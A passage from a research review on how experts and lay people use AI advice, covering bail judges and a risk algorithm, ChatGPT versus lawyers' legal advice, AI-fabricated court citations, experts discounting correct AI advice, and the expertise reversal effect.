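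Greater familiarity did not produce better decisions by the strict standard, which requires people with AI to outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Fok and Weld count both of Wang and Yin's tasks among the 21 results that did not meet it. They also include two results from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan et al., 2021), one on income and one on reoffending. In that study, seeing the AI's predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations added anything. People could tell to some extent when the AI was right or wrong, and explanations did not significantly change that ability. On subjects where most people have some opinions but little training, they may already use what they know when they look at a case, and a list of weights gives them few new ways to apply it.

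## Judges, lawyers and people without a lawyer

The lay people in Wang and Yin's experiment predicted whether defendants would reoffend, but their answers didn't affect whether anyone went to jail. Bail judges make a similar prediction when they decide, often with an algorithm's recommendation, whether someone charged with a crime goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether judges who overruled such an algorithm made better decisions than it did.

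Angelova and colleagues used 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The law there required judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, meaning missed court dates and new arrests before the case ended. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 version of the paper. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

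For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also listed the facts behind the scores, such as the defendant's age at first arrest. The judges had learned the scoring system and could work out the points themselves, but the report did not give reasons for the recommendation. The study is therefore evidence about how experts use scores and a recommendation without a full explanation.

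Judges usually made their decisions before the hearing, based on this report. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

### Was the judge or the algorithm right?

A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends may be stricter rather than better at predicting, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

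The other difficulty is that the algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody knows whether they would have missed court. The researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so that different judges saw similar defendants. For each judge, they plotted the share of defendants released against the share of those released who went on to misbehave. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, which gave an expected misconduct rate of 14.7% if everyone were released. The same method gave 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, who made up just over 80% of the total.

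A judge who released that share of defendants would need a misconduct rate below 13.8% to beat the algorithm. Releasing the same share by lottery would result in a rate of about 14.7%. On average, the judges' rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than the lottery.

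Both shares are uncertain. The first has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from almost zero to more than a fifth. The second has a margin of about 28 points. The average loss of 2.4 points is much more certain, with a margin of about one point.

The defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone. Since the judges detained 17% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the defendants they detained would have misbehaved if released. The 9% could be off by about 12 points, because any error in the 14.7% estimate produces an error about six times as large in the 9%. Even so, the defendants the judges detained do not seem to have been much more likely to misbehave than those they released.

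Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, since the judges may have cared about something other than the total number of missed court dates and arrests. Under this weighting, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% did worse in every subgroup of defendants the researchers checked, including those of different races and ages.

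### What the better judges did differently

Years of experience did not predict which judges did well, and neither did a law degree, a past job as a prosecutor, political party or how often the judge overruled the algorithm. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That result was barely statistically significant, and with about eight characteristics tested, one could easily reach significance by chance.

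The paper also defines "high-skill" loosely. The group includes any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would count. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rates were 3.5 points above it. The difference was not all luck, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half.

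Both groups used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have:

| | Low-skill judges, compared with high-skill judges |
|---|---|
| No telephone number, or an address in another state | Less likely to release, although neither predicted much misconduct |
| Warning signs noted by court staff, such as a threat to a victim | More likely to release, although these did predict misconduct |
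| Money bail | Set it 9.9 points more often for defendants with similar scores |
| Treatment for drug or alcohol problems | Required it 9.3 points less often |

The low-skill judges also reacted to unrelated cases. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, usually someone another judge had released. The high-skill judges' rate did not change. In a survey, the low-skill judges gave more importance than the high-skill judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

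These comparisons are only suggestive, because the judges differ in many ways that the researchers could not observe. They fit the point of Fok and Weld's loan example, that an expert can improve on good advice only by adding facts missing from the record. Most of the judges added facts, but the wrong ones. As with the radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study, long experience did not distinguish those who gained from those who lost. All 62 were working judges, so the study does not show how an untrained person would have done with the same report.

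Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with a recommendation changing the consequences judges face for a decision, for instance because a release is easier to defend if the algorithm recommended it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants on the algorithm's recommendation just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, misconduct hardly changed, and nothing suggests that they had learned more about the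 algorithm in the meantime.

### Legal advice from a lawyer or from ChatGPT

Unlike a judge, most people with a legal question have no case record and no legal training. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 288 people living in the UK. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. For each question, a specialist lawyer and ChatGPT-4o each wrote a short paragraph in answer. Each participant saw nine answers from lawyers and nine from ChatGPT, each to a different question. In two of the experiments, participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

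| Average confidence in acting on the advice | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated with new participants (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People preferred ChatGPT's advice by a small but statistically significant margin when the source was hidden, but showed no significant preference when they knew the source. The labels may not have removed the preference, since the evidence that they made a difference is only "anecdotal" on the paper's own scale. Ratings were also high in every condition, with people saying they would act on a paragraph of legal advice from a stranger whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

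In the third experiment, 110 other people judged whether a lawyer or a language model had written each answer. They did slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, the average participant would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was accurate, so their experiments cannot measure overreliance. In one of their examples, a man's council had rejected his plan for a metal fence and told him to put up a basic timber one. ChatGPT advised him to comply with the council and cited two planning Acts. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission and that the rules do not restrict its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A planning lawyer reading ChatGPT's answer would ask straight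 away whether the man needed permission at all, but a lay reader might not know to ask and could be reassured by the cited Acts and sensible tone.

In another case, a client gave a wrong or incomplete name for the law on his father's traffic ticket. The lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to. ChatGPT repeated the client's name for the law and explained what that law prohibited.

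The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, since ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read. Lawyers seldom answer in one paragraph, and the three lawyers' writing styles may not represent the profession. No lawyers rated the advice, so the study cannot compare experts with the public.

### A reason that anyone can look up

Legal advice often comes with an unusual kind of explanation, a citation to an earlier case. Anyone with access to a legal database can check, without training, whether the case exists and whether the quoted words appear in it. It is harder to judge whether the case supports the argument and whether the argument helps the client.

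Language models sometimes invent court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, based on a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

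Expertise helps lawyers spot an invented case less than it helps radiologists spot a false nodule. Charlotin told AFP that "no lawyer knows all past cases", so the only way to be sure that a citation is real is to check it. Lawyers have the advantage of knowing that they need to check and how to do it, but some still don't check. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose law clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft written with Claude, an AI chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotes that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

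Part of the explanation may be that people weigh the effort of checking against its value, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, calculated that the median payment was $3,000 among the American lawyers' cases that involved money. If one brief in 20 contained an invented case and the court always noticed, checking every citation would save a lawyer an average of $150 per brief in payments, which is less than many lawyers charge for an hour. That leaves out the harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation, and a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it even if checking costs more than it saves.

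### Why the count gives no error rate

On 12 October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Vaquill downloaded the American entries and found that 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The split was similar in June, when there were 1,058 American cases and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at about 60% to 40%.

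Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so these figures do not show that lawyers check more carefully than the public. If self-represented people had filed 100,000 documents written with AI and lawyers 50,000, the database would hold 0.9% of the first group's AI-written filings and 1.2% of the second's, and lawyers would look more careless. If lawyers had filed 200,000, their rate would be 0.3%, and they would look more careful. The same problem affects comparisons between tools. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots, but those tools may have fewer recorded errors only because fewer filings were prepared with them.

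The count of errors is incomplete too. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons why many fake citations never reach the database: nobody spots them, a judge spots them but doesn't mention them in a decision, or the decision comes from a state trial court and is not published where researchers can easily find it. Any of these could affect lawyers and self-represented people unequally. The entries also contain some mistakes. When a researcher at Stanford CIS (2025) selected the American cases involving lawyers, two of the 117 were about self-represented people and one was a duplicate.

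The number of cases also depends on what a database includes. A different database, described in Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*, contains 295 Australian cases, 81% of them involving self-represented people. Charlotin's database had only 74 Australian cases when AFP reported on it in 2026. The gap may be partly because the larger database includes real but irrelevant law and inaccurate witness statements.

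The database's growth is also hard to interpret, because more people may be using AI, courts may be looking harder, or more readers may be sending cases to Charlotin. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of 712 in December 2025, so the database tripled in about ten months. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

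Researchers could test whether legal expertise helps people find errors by giving lawyers, law students and lay people the same AI-written brief, with a known number of invented, misquoted and irrelevant cases, and counting how many each group found. Neither the study by Schneiders and colleagues nor the court records include that comparison, so they are less direct evidence about expertise than the experiments with X-rays and skin photographs.

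### Real citations that don't help

Invented cases are the easiest legal errors to catch, but a litigant who looks up every citation can still lose because of other errors. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a filing that a judge in Washington State believed a chatbot had written. It cited and described the law accurately, but none of that law was relevant to the case. A lay person who checked the citations would have found that they were all real, and might have become more confident in a useless argument. Correct explanations had a similar effect in *Fool Me Once?*, where they led doctors to accept wrong diagnoses.

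The Hindustan Times article cites two unpublished papers on American civil cases, which found large increases in filings by self-represented people using AI and no apparent change in their win rate. AI may still have helped some of them. If 100 claims with five wins become 200 claims with ten wins, five more people have won, but 95 more have lost. In Australia's higher courts, where a high proportion of the extra filings are appeals by people who had already lost, the loser often has to pay the other side's costs.

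## Tutors, quiz players and analysts who discounted correct advice

People who know a field often reject good advice, the opposite of the mistake made by a litigant who trusts a chatbot and files its irrelevant argument. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, for example, gave the AI's probabilities only about a quarter of full weight.

### Tutors judging praise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Each participant read messages that tutors had written to students who had just solved a maths problem, and judged whether each one was effective praise. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort rather than talent, so "good job" does not qualify. Two senior tutors had labelled the messages, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. Both groups first took a short lesson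 on these criteria.

They then judged 20 messages with each of five displays. One had no AI, and the other four showed a verdict from GPT-4, either alone, with the relevant phrases highlighted, with written reasons, or with both. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 80% and made its first five verdicts correct, so that early errors would not discourage people from relying on it.

| Share of messages judged wrongly | Tutors, AI right | Lay people, AI right | Tutors, AI wrong | Lay people, AI wrong |
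|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 20.6% | 13.4% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Highlighting | 20.2% | 9.9% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Highlighting and reasons | 16.0% | 8.3% | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| Same kinds of message, verdict hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% | 51.6% | 53.6% |

Because there were only two possible answers, these are also the rates at which people rejected right verdicts and followed wrong ones. Averaged over the four AI displays, tutors rejected 18% of right verdicts and followed 70% of wrong ones, while lay people rejected 11% and followed 80%.

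Someone who always followed the AI would have judged 80 of every 100 messages correctly. Tutors lost 14.5 of those by rejecting right verdicts and gained 6.1 by rejecting wrong ones, which left them at 71.6. Lay people lost 8.6 and gained 4.1, and finished at 75.5. Tutors overruled the AI on about 21 messages in 100 and lay people on about 13, but both groups were right only about three times in ten when they did so. If both groups kept these habits with other systems, tutors would do better than lay people only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

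The lay people's lead in accuracy is less certain than the difference in how often each group followed the AI. The lead was significant with highlighting, alone or combined with written reasons, but not with written reasons alone (p = 0.345) or the verdict alone (p = 0.097). Lay people were already 1.8 points ahead without AI, and the researchers found no significant evidence that AI widened the gap.

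That starting point also makes the study a poor test of the checking hypothesis. The tutors, whose average age was 22, judged 69.6% of messages correctly on their own, compared with 71.4% for lay people who had just learned the rule. If the tutors' training didn't help them judge messages correctly, it probably didn't help them notice wrong answers either.

Written reasons made both groups follow the AI more. They raised the share of wrong verdicts that people followed by about 6 percentage points and lowered the share of right verdicts that people rejected by about 3 (p = 0.004 for each). Highlighting alone had no significant effect on either. The AI was right on 80 of every 100 messages, so per 100 messages, written reasons gained people about 2.5 correct judgments by making them reject fewer right verdicts and lost them about 1.2 by making them follow more wrong ones. This net gain in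 accuracy was not statistically significant, and highlighting brought no significant gain either. Both kinds of explanation increased the time people spent on each message from about 6 or 7 seconds with the verdict alone to between 10 and 13.

Written reasons led tutors to follow 7.7 percentage points more of the wrong verdicts, compared with 4.5 points more for lay people. The difference may be due to chance, but the checking hypothesis predicts that written reasons would sway tutors less than lay people.

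### Quiz players who mostly took the advice

The experienced players in *AI, Take the Wheel* rejected very little good advice. The 23 players, who had competed for 3.2 years on average, formed nine teams for two tournaments. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI "teammates", each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%, and choosing the better one with hindsight 77.6%.

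The paper reports that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and that the AI misled them 1.7% of the time. These are shares of different totals:

- The 3.9% is a share of 998 decisions in which, by the paper's definition, the team was wrong at first and at least one AI had the right answer. It amounts to about 39 decisions.
- The 1.7% is a share of 666 decisions in which the team was right at first and at least one AI was wrong. It amounts to about 11 decisions.

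The totals cannot fit these definitions exactly, because a team's first answer is either right or wrong, but the two totals add up to more than 1,440. The 666 also seem to include many decisions in which neither AI was wrong. In 421 of them the AIs agreed with each other, and no team gave up a right answer. In the other 245 the AIs disagreed, so at least one was wrong, and teams gave up a right answer 4.5% of the time. This 4.5% rate is probably a fairer measure of how often teams followed misleading advice.

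Most of the refusals came from confident teams, which kept a wrong answer in 16.9% of 178 decisions, compared with 1.1% of 820 for unsure teams. About half of the refusals came from 31 decisions in which one AI had made the same mistake as the team and the other had the right answer. Although the players were experienced, they kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of these.

The displayed confidence scores were of little use because the AIs came from different designers and used different models, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. On a question about the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The team had already said nitrogen and kept that answer.

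One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams relied on when they revised an answer that the two AIs did not agree on. Teams relied on their own knowledge in 75.2% of these 307 decisions and were right 90.9% of the time. They relied on the AI's explanation in 9.8% of decisions and were right in 83.3% of those, and on its confidence score in 3.6% and were right in 54.5%. The last figure comes from only about 11 decisions, but the paper also found that using the scores to settle disagreements between people and AI worked little better than chance.

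Teams switched away from wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, an AI reporting 95% confidence agreed with the players' own answer, while another AI gave a different answer at 80%. The players preferred the second AI's citation, switched, and were right. However, players were also drawn to any explanation containing quotation marks, which were only a weak sign that the AI was right. The explanations weren't randomly assigned, so those that cited clues may have come from better AIs or accompanied easier questions.

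The players may have been so much more willing than the tutors to take advice because people know when they can't remember an answer. In about half of the decisions, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in one, and it then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. A tutor reading a line of praise always has some opinion about it, and a mistaken opinion feels much like a correct one.

### Analysts and chess players

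Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Logg and colleagues as an example of experts losing accuracy by ignoring advice. The experiment compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 online participants. They all estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the probabilities of three events, including Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union by a certain date. They then saw advice and answered again. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, and others that the same advice came from people.

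The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An analyst who starts at 60%, sees advice of 20% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The lay people gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's rather than a person's, while the professionals gave it little weight under either label. The lay people's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice had the algorithm label, and about as accurate when it had the human label.

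The evidence that the professionals discounted advice is strong, but the evidence that this made their forecasts less accurate is weaker because it comes from only three events. That is too few to establish how much accuracy national-security professionals usually lose by ignoring such advice. The researchers scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible), and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The advice scored 0.08 and 0.42 on two events. On the third, it gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. Sanctions came on 29 December, so the advice scored 1.55. If they had come a few days later, it would have scored 0.03.

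Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* describes a study by Renaud Foucart and Maya Jalloul in which most chess players stuck to their first ideas after seeing expert suggestions. The strongest players were the most likely to follow a suggestion when it would help them. The researchers estimate that following good advice whenever it was likely to help would have raised the share of right answers by 22 percentage points among stronger players and 30 among weaker ones. Foucart suggests that a willingness to listen may be part of why the strong players are strong. The study compares skill levels only among people who already play chess.

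Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, found in an online experiment that people with more expertise in the task trusted an AI aid less. They concluded that explanations are vital for users with high expertise and may be overrated for users with little. But Gaube's radiologists showed that lower trust does not always mean people reject more advice.

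### Deserved and undeserved confidence

By Fok and Weld's standard, an expert is right to overrule an AI when the expert's own answer is more likely to be correct. The quiz teams were usually right when they relied on their own knowledge, and so were Tschandl's confident skin specialists. The tutors had much less reason to trust themselves. When they judged messages without seeing the AI's verdict and their answer differed from it, they were right only about a third of the time.

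Some of the discounting therefore looks like overconfidence. The clearest evidence comes from Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment with financial decisions, in which some participants first chose an option that was plainly inferior to the one the AI recommended. When self-rated experts in the group that always received advice made this mistake later in the series, they accepted the correction only 41.4% of the time. Nobody checked their credentials, so the result concerns people who believe they are experts.

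Lay people overrate their own judgment too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people working alone on visual puzzles rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 but solved only 37%. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. They preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's 88% of the time, but to their own only 66% of the time. People were less willing to give up their own judgment than someone else's, which fits the professionals' refusal of advice from both people and algorithms. Experts may differ from lay people mainly in being more confident in their own judgment.

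### An AI that sometimes gave no advice

Considering advice also takes effort, so Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people would take an AI's advice more seriously if it sometimes declined to give any. They told one group that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful. In fact it abstained at random on two of the eight decisions, with the message "No advice available." Its abstentions therefore did not indicate whether it was unsure, and its advice was no better than the advice the other group received.

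| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups of users (p = 0.027). Most of the benefit for self-rated experts seems to have come from preventing a decline. Among experts whose first choice was inferior, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the series when it always advised, and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes abstained. These comparisons use only 182 answers, and the decline when the AI always advised was not quite significant (p = 0.082).

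The paper attributes the effect to lower mental effort. Self-rated experts whose AI sometimes abstained reported less effort (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while other participants reported no change. But the paper estimates that lower effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point gain in experts' acceptance. Participants rated their effort after finishing the decisions, so those who had disagreed with the AI may have remembered the task as harder.

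Fewer disagreements with the AI could be another explanation. In the group that always got advice, the AI recommended a different option on those two turns, which could have irritated people who were sure of their choice. But self-rated experts who had seen more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later.

### Past errors, identity and accountability

Research by Dietvorst and colleagues, which Chen, Li and colleagues cite, found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when that is unwise. Experts notice more mistakes, as Nourani's insect specialists did, so they may have more reason to distrust a system. The quiz players could mute an AI teammate in the part of the game where it answered on its own. One team asked to mute its AI immediately after it guessed "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Muting was often sensible. Eight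 of the nine teams scored more by muting AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment.

Experts also discount advice when they have seen no errors in it, so past errors cannot be the whole explanation. The national-security professionals received no feedback on the advice before deciding how much weight to give it. The AI in the financial experiment never gave bad advice, and its users never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The tutors saw only correct verdicts at the start.

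Professional identity is a plausible cause, but none of these experiments measured whether people whose job is to judge feel that deferring to a machine makes their work look less skilled. The national-security professionals also discounted advice from people, which suggests that they were not simply protecting their profession from machines. The self-rated financial experts had no professional standing to protect in the experiment, yet they rejected more advice than the other participants.

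Being accountable for their decisions could make experts either more or less likely to follow an AI. Chen, Li and colleagues ask who would answer for the errors if an AI made the decisions, but their tutors did not have to justify their judgments to anyone. A doctor who expects to explain a mistake to a patient may prefer that it came from their own reasoning. But following the AI can be easier to defend, as it may have been for the judges in Albright's study. Researchers could test which effect is stronger among tutors by telling a random half that a supervisor would ask them to defend each verdict, then comparing how often each half overruled the AI.

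## The expertise reversal effect and how far it fits AI explanations

The explanation itself may also cause experts to do badly with an AI. Education researchers have found that guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the material, which they call the expertise reversal effect. If the effect applies to AI advice, even a correct explanation that a novice needs could make an expert slower or less accurate.

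### Why help can get in the way

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the late 1980s, predicts the expertise reversal effect. The theory starts from the limits of working memory, which lets a person consciously think about only a few new items at once. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and it stores knowledge in schemas, organised units that each take up only one place in working memory. A learner driver has to think separately about the clutch, the gear lever and the mirrors, while an experienced driver thinks "change down" and has attention left for the traffic.

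Beginners who lack the right schema have to search for an answer by trial and error, which fills their working memory and leaves little room for learning. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, describes guidance as a partial substitute for the missing knowledge, since it tells beginners how to handle the task. More advanced learners already have that knowledge, so the same guidance teaches them nothing new and takes up working memory as they match it with what they know.

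Whether a learner needs guidance depends on how hard the material is for them. Kalyuga describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which school students learned chemistry from a simulation of a gas. Adding pictures, such as burners to represent temperature, helped students who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. But when the simulation covered temperature, pressure and volume at once, the pictures helped both groups.

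Overloaded memory may not be the only cause. McNamara and colleagues found that readers who knew the subject did better on problem-solving questions after reading a science text with fewer explanations. They thought the gaps in the text made these readers think harder, while Kalyuga thinks the result could also be a case of expertise reversal.

### Apprentices and a cutting-speed chart

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller tested the theory by training the same people from beginners to skilled users of a chart that shows how fast a drill or lathe should turn for a given material. In *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction* (2000), they gave inexperienced trade apprentices the chart with written explanations, spoken explanations, both or neither. *When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000) describes how the comparison between spoken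 explanations and the chart alone changed as the apprentices improved.

At the first stage, apprentices who had the spoken explanations clicked on a step and heard an instruction through headphones, such as to look up the range of cutting speeds for bronze. Animations and highlights pointed out the relevant part of the chart. The other apprentices saw the chart without headings, highlights or animations. All the apprentices then did the same intensive practice on a computer.

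Before the practice, apprentices with only the chart did very poorly on a multiple-choice test, and those with spoken explanations did much better. After the practice, the two groups did not differ significantly. After more practice, apprentices with only the chart scored higher and found the material easier.

According to Kalyuga's 2007 review, the explanations had an advantage of 1.18 standard deviations among beginners and a disadvantage of 0.62 among trained apprentices. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, these differences would be about 18 points for beginners and 9 points for trained apprentices.

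By the last stage, however, the way the explanation was played had changed as well as the apprentices' skill. At first they chose when to hear each step. In the final comparison, the explanation started at once and ran without a break for the 45 seconds the chart was on screen, so nobody could skip it. This may have caused some of the harm, and Kalyuga recommends letting experienced learners turn spoken explanations off.

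Experts can often ignore an AI's explanation, as the mycologists did with the mushroom charts, so a reversal seems most likely with displays that are hard to ignore. For example, a radiologist who has seen a box drawn on an X-ray can't go back to looking at the image without it.

### Reversed, smaller or absent

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 results from 60 experiments in a 2025 meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect. The experiments had 5,924 participants, according to The eLearning Coach. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, reports that learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with more support, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations better with less.

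These are medium-sized effects. A randomly chosen beginner with more support would outscore one with less about 64% of the time, and a knowledgeable learner with less support would outscore one with more about 62% of the time. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in language and the humanities.

The average is a true reversal, because support helped one group and harmed the other. Single experiments under the same name often found something weaker, as these examples from Kalyuga's review show:

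| Effect of more guidance, in standard deviations | Beginners | More advanced learners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken explanations of a chart | +1.18 | −0.62 | Reversed |
| Worked examples in programming circuits | +0.90 | +0.23 | Smaller |
| Computer simulation added to a text | +0.62 | 0.00 | Absent |

Researchers also use the word "reversal" when the harm to advanced learners could be due to chance. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes a geometry experiment by Kalyuga and Sweller as a replication of the expertise reversal effect. Students who knew less did significantly better on a final test if they had studied worked solutions to half the problems than if they had solved them all. For students who knew more, the difference was not significant.

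Kalyuga's review reports that worked solutions had an effect of −0.36 standard deviations on these stronger students. That group had only 21 students, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.2 to +0.5. The experiment is good evidence that worked solutions helped the weaker students more, but poor evidence that they harmed the stronger ones.

An AI tool should hide explanations from experts if they make experts less accurate, but if they don't affect experts' accuracy, showing them only takes up reading time.

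### From lessons to advice

Applied to AI, cognitive load theory predicts that novices will gain from detailed explanations and that experts will lose time or accuracy by reading what they already know. Experts should still gain on unusually hard cases, as the more knowledgeable chemistry students did when the simulation covered all three quantities. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' second experiment partly fit this prediction, since arrows seemed to help them most on the hardest patient.

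But the theory is about learning. Kalyuga's apprentices studied an explanation and then took a test on what they had learned, whereas a doctor using AI makes the decision while the explanation is on the screen. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, separates how well people perform with AI from how well they later perform without it. It warns that novices may gain the most while using AI but also have the most to lose, because the AI can spare them the effort that builds expertise.

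People may learn little from AI explanations in any case. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Gajos and Mamykina found that AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own ability to make decisions, even though the explanations contained facts people could have learned. One example in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) is "Avocados are a significant source of fat", which people could remember and use the next time they chose between meals.

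A second mismatch is that the guidance in these education experiments is correct, while an AI's explanation may support a wrong answer. The theory treats the effort of matching guidance with existing knowledge as waste, which makes sense for someone learning from a reliable textbook. With an AI, the same effort can catch errors, as the checking hypothesis proposes. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border already knows that this is a warning sign, but comparing the explanation with the photograph may reveal that the border is regular and the AI has made a mistake. Checking is worthwhile only if the errors it catches matter more than the time it takes, the trade-off that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe.

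"Expert" also means something different in the two fields. Kalyuga applies it to anyone who can do one class of tasks fluently, so a preschool child could be an expert at folding paper. By that definition, the primary care physicians in the skin study by Xu and colleagues were hardly experts at naming a disease from a photograph, since they were usually wrong on their own. According to the theory, they should benefit from detailed guidance.

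### What the earlier cases show

Arrows on chest X-rays give only weak support for the expertise reversal effect. They helped non-radiologists more than radiologists, but the difference could easily be chance, and the radiologists gained too. In the skin study, lay people did best with written reasons and physicians did worst with them. This seems to fit the effect better, but the physicians' loss compared with seeing the AI's prediction alone was not significant. Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw a short answer, which is the opposite of what the effect predicts.

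AI explanations can also harm skilled people by making them accept more wrong advice, and this harm is easy to mistake for expertise reversal. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, written reasons made the best students less accurate when the AI was wrong but more accurate when it was right.

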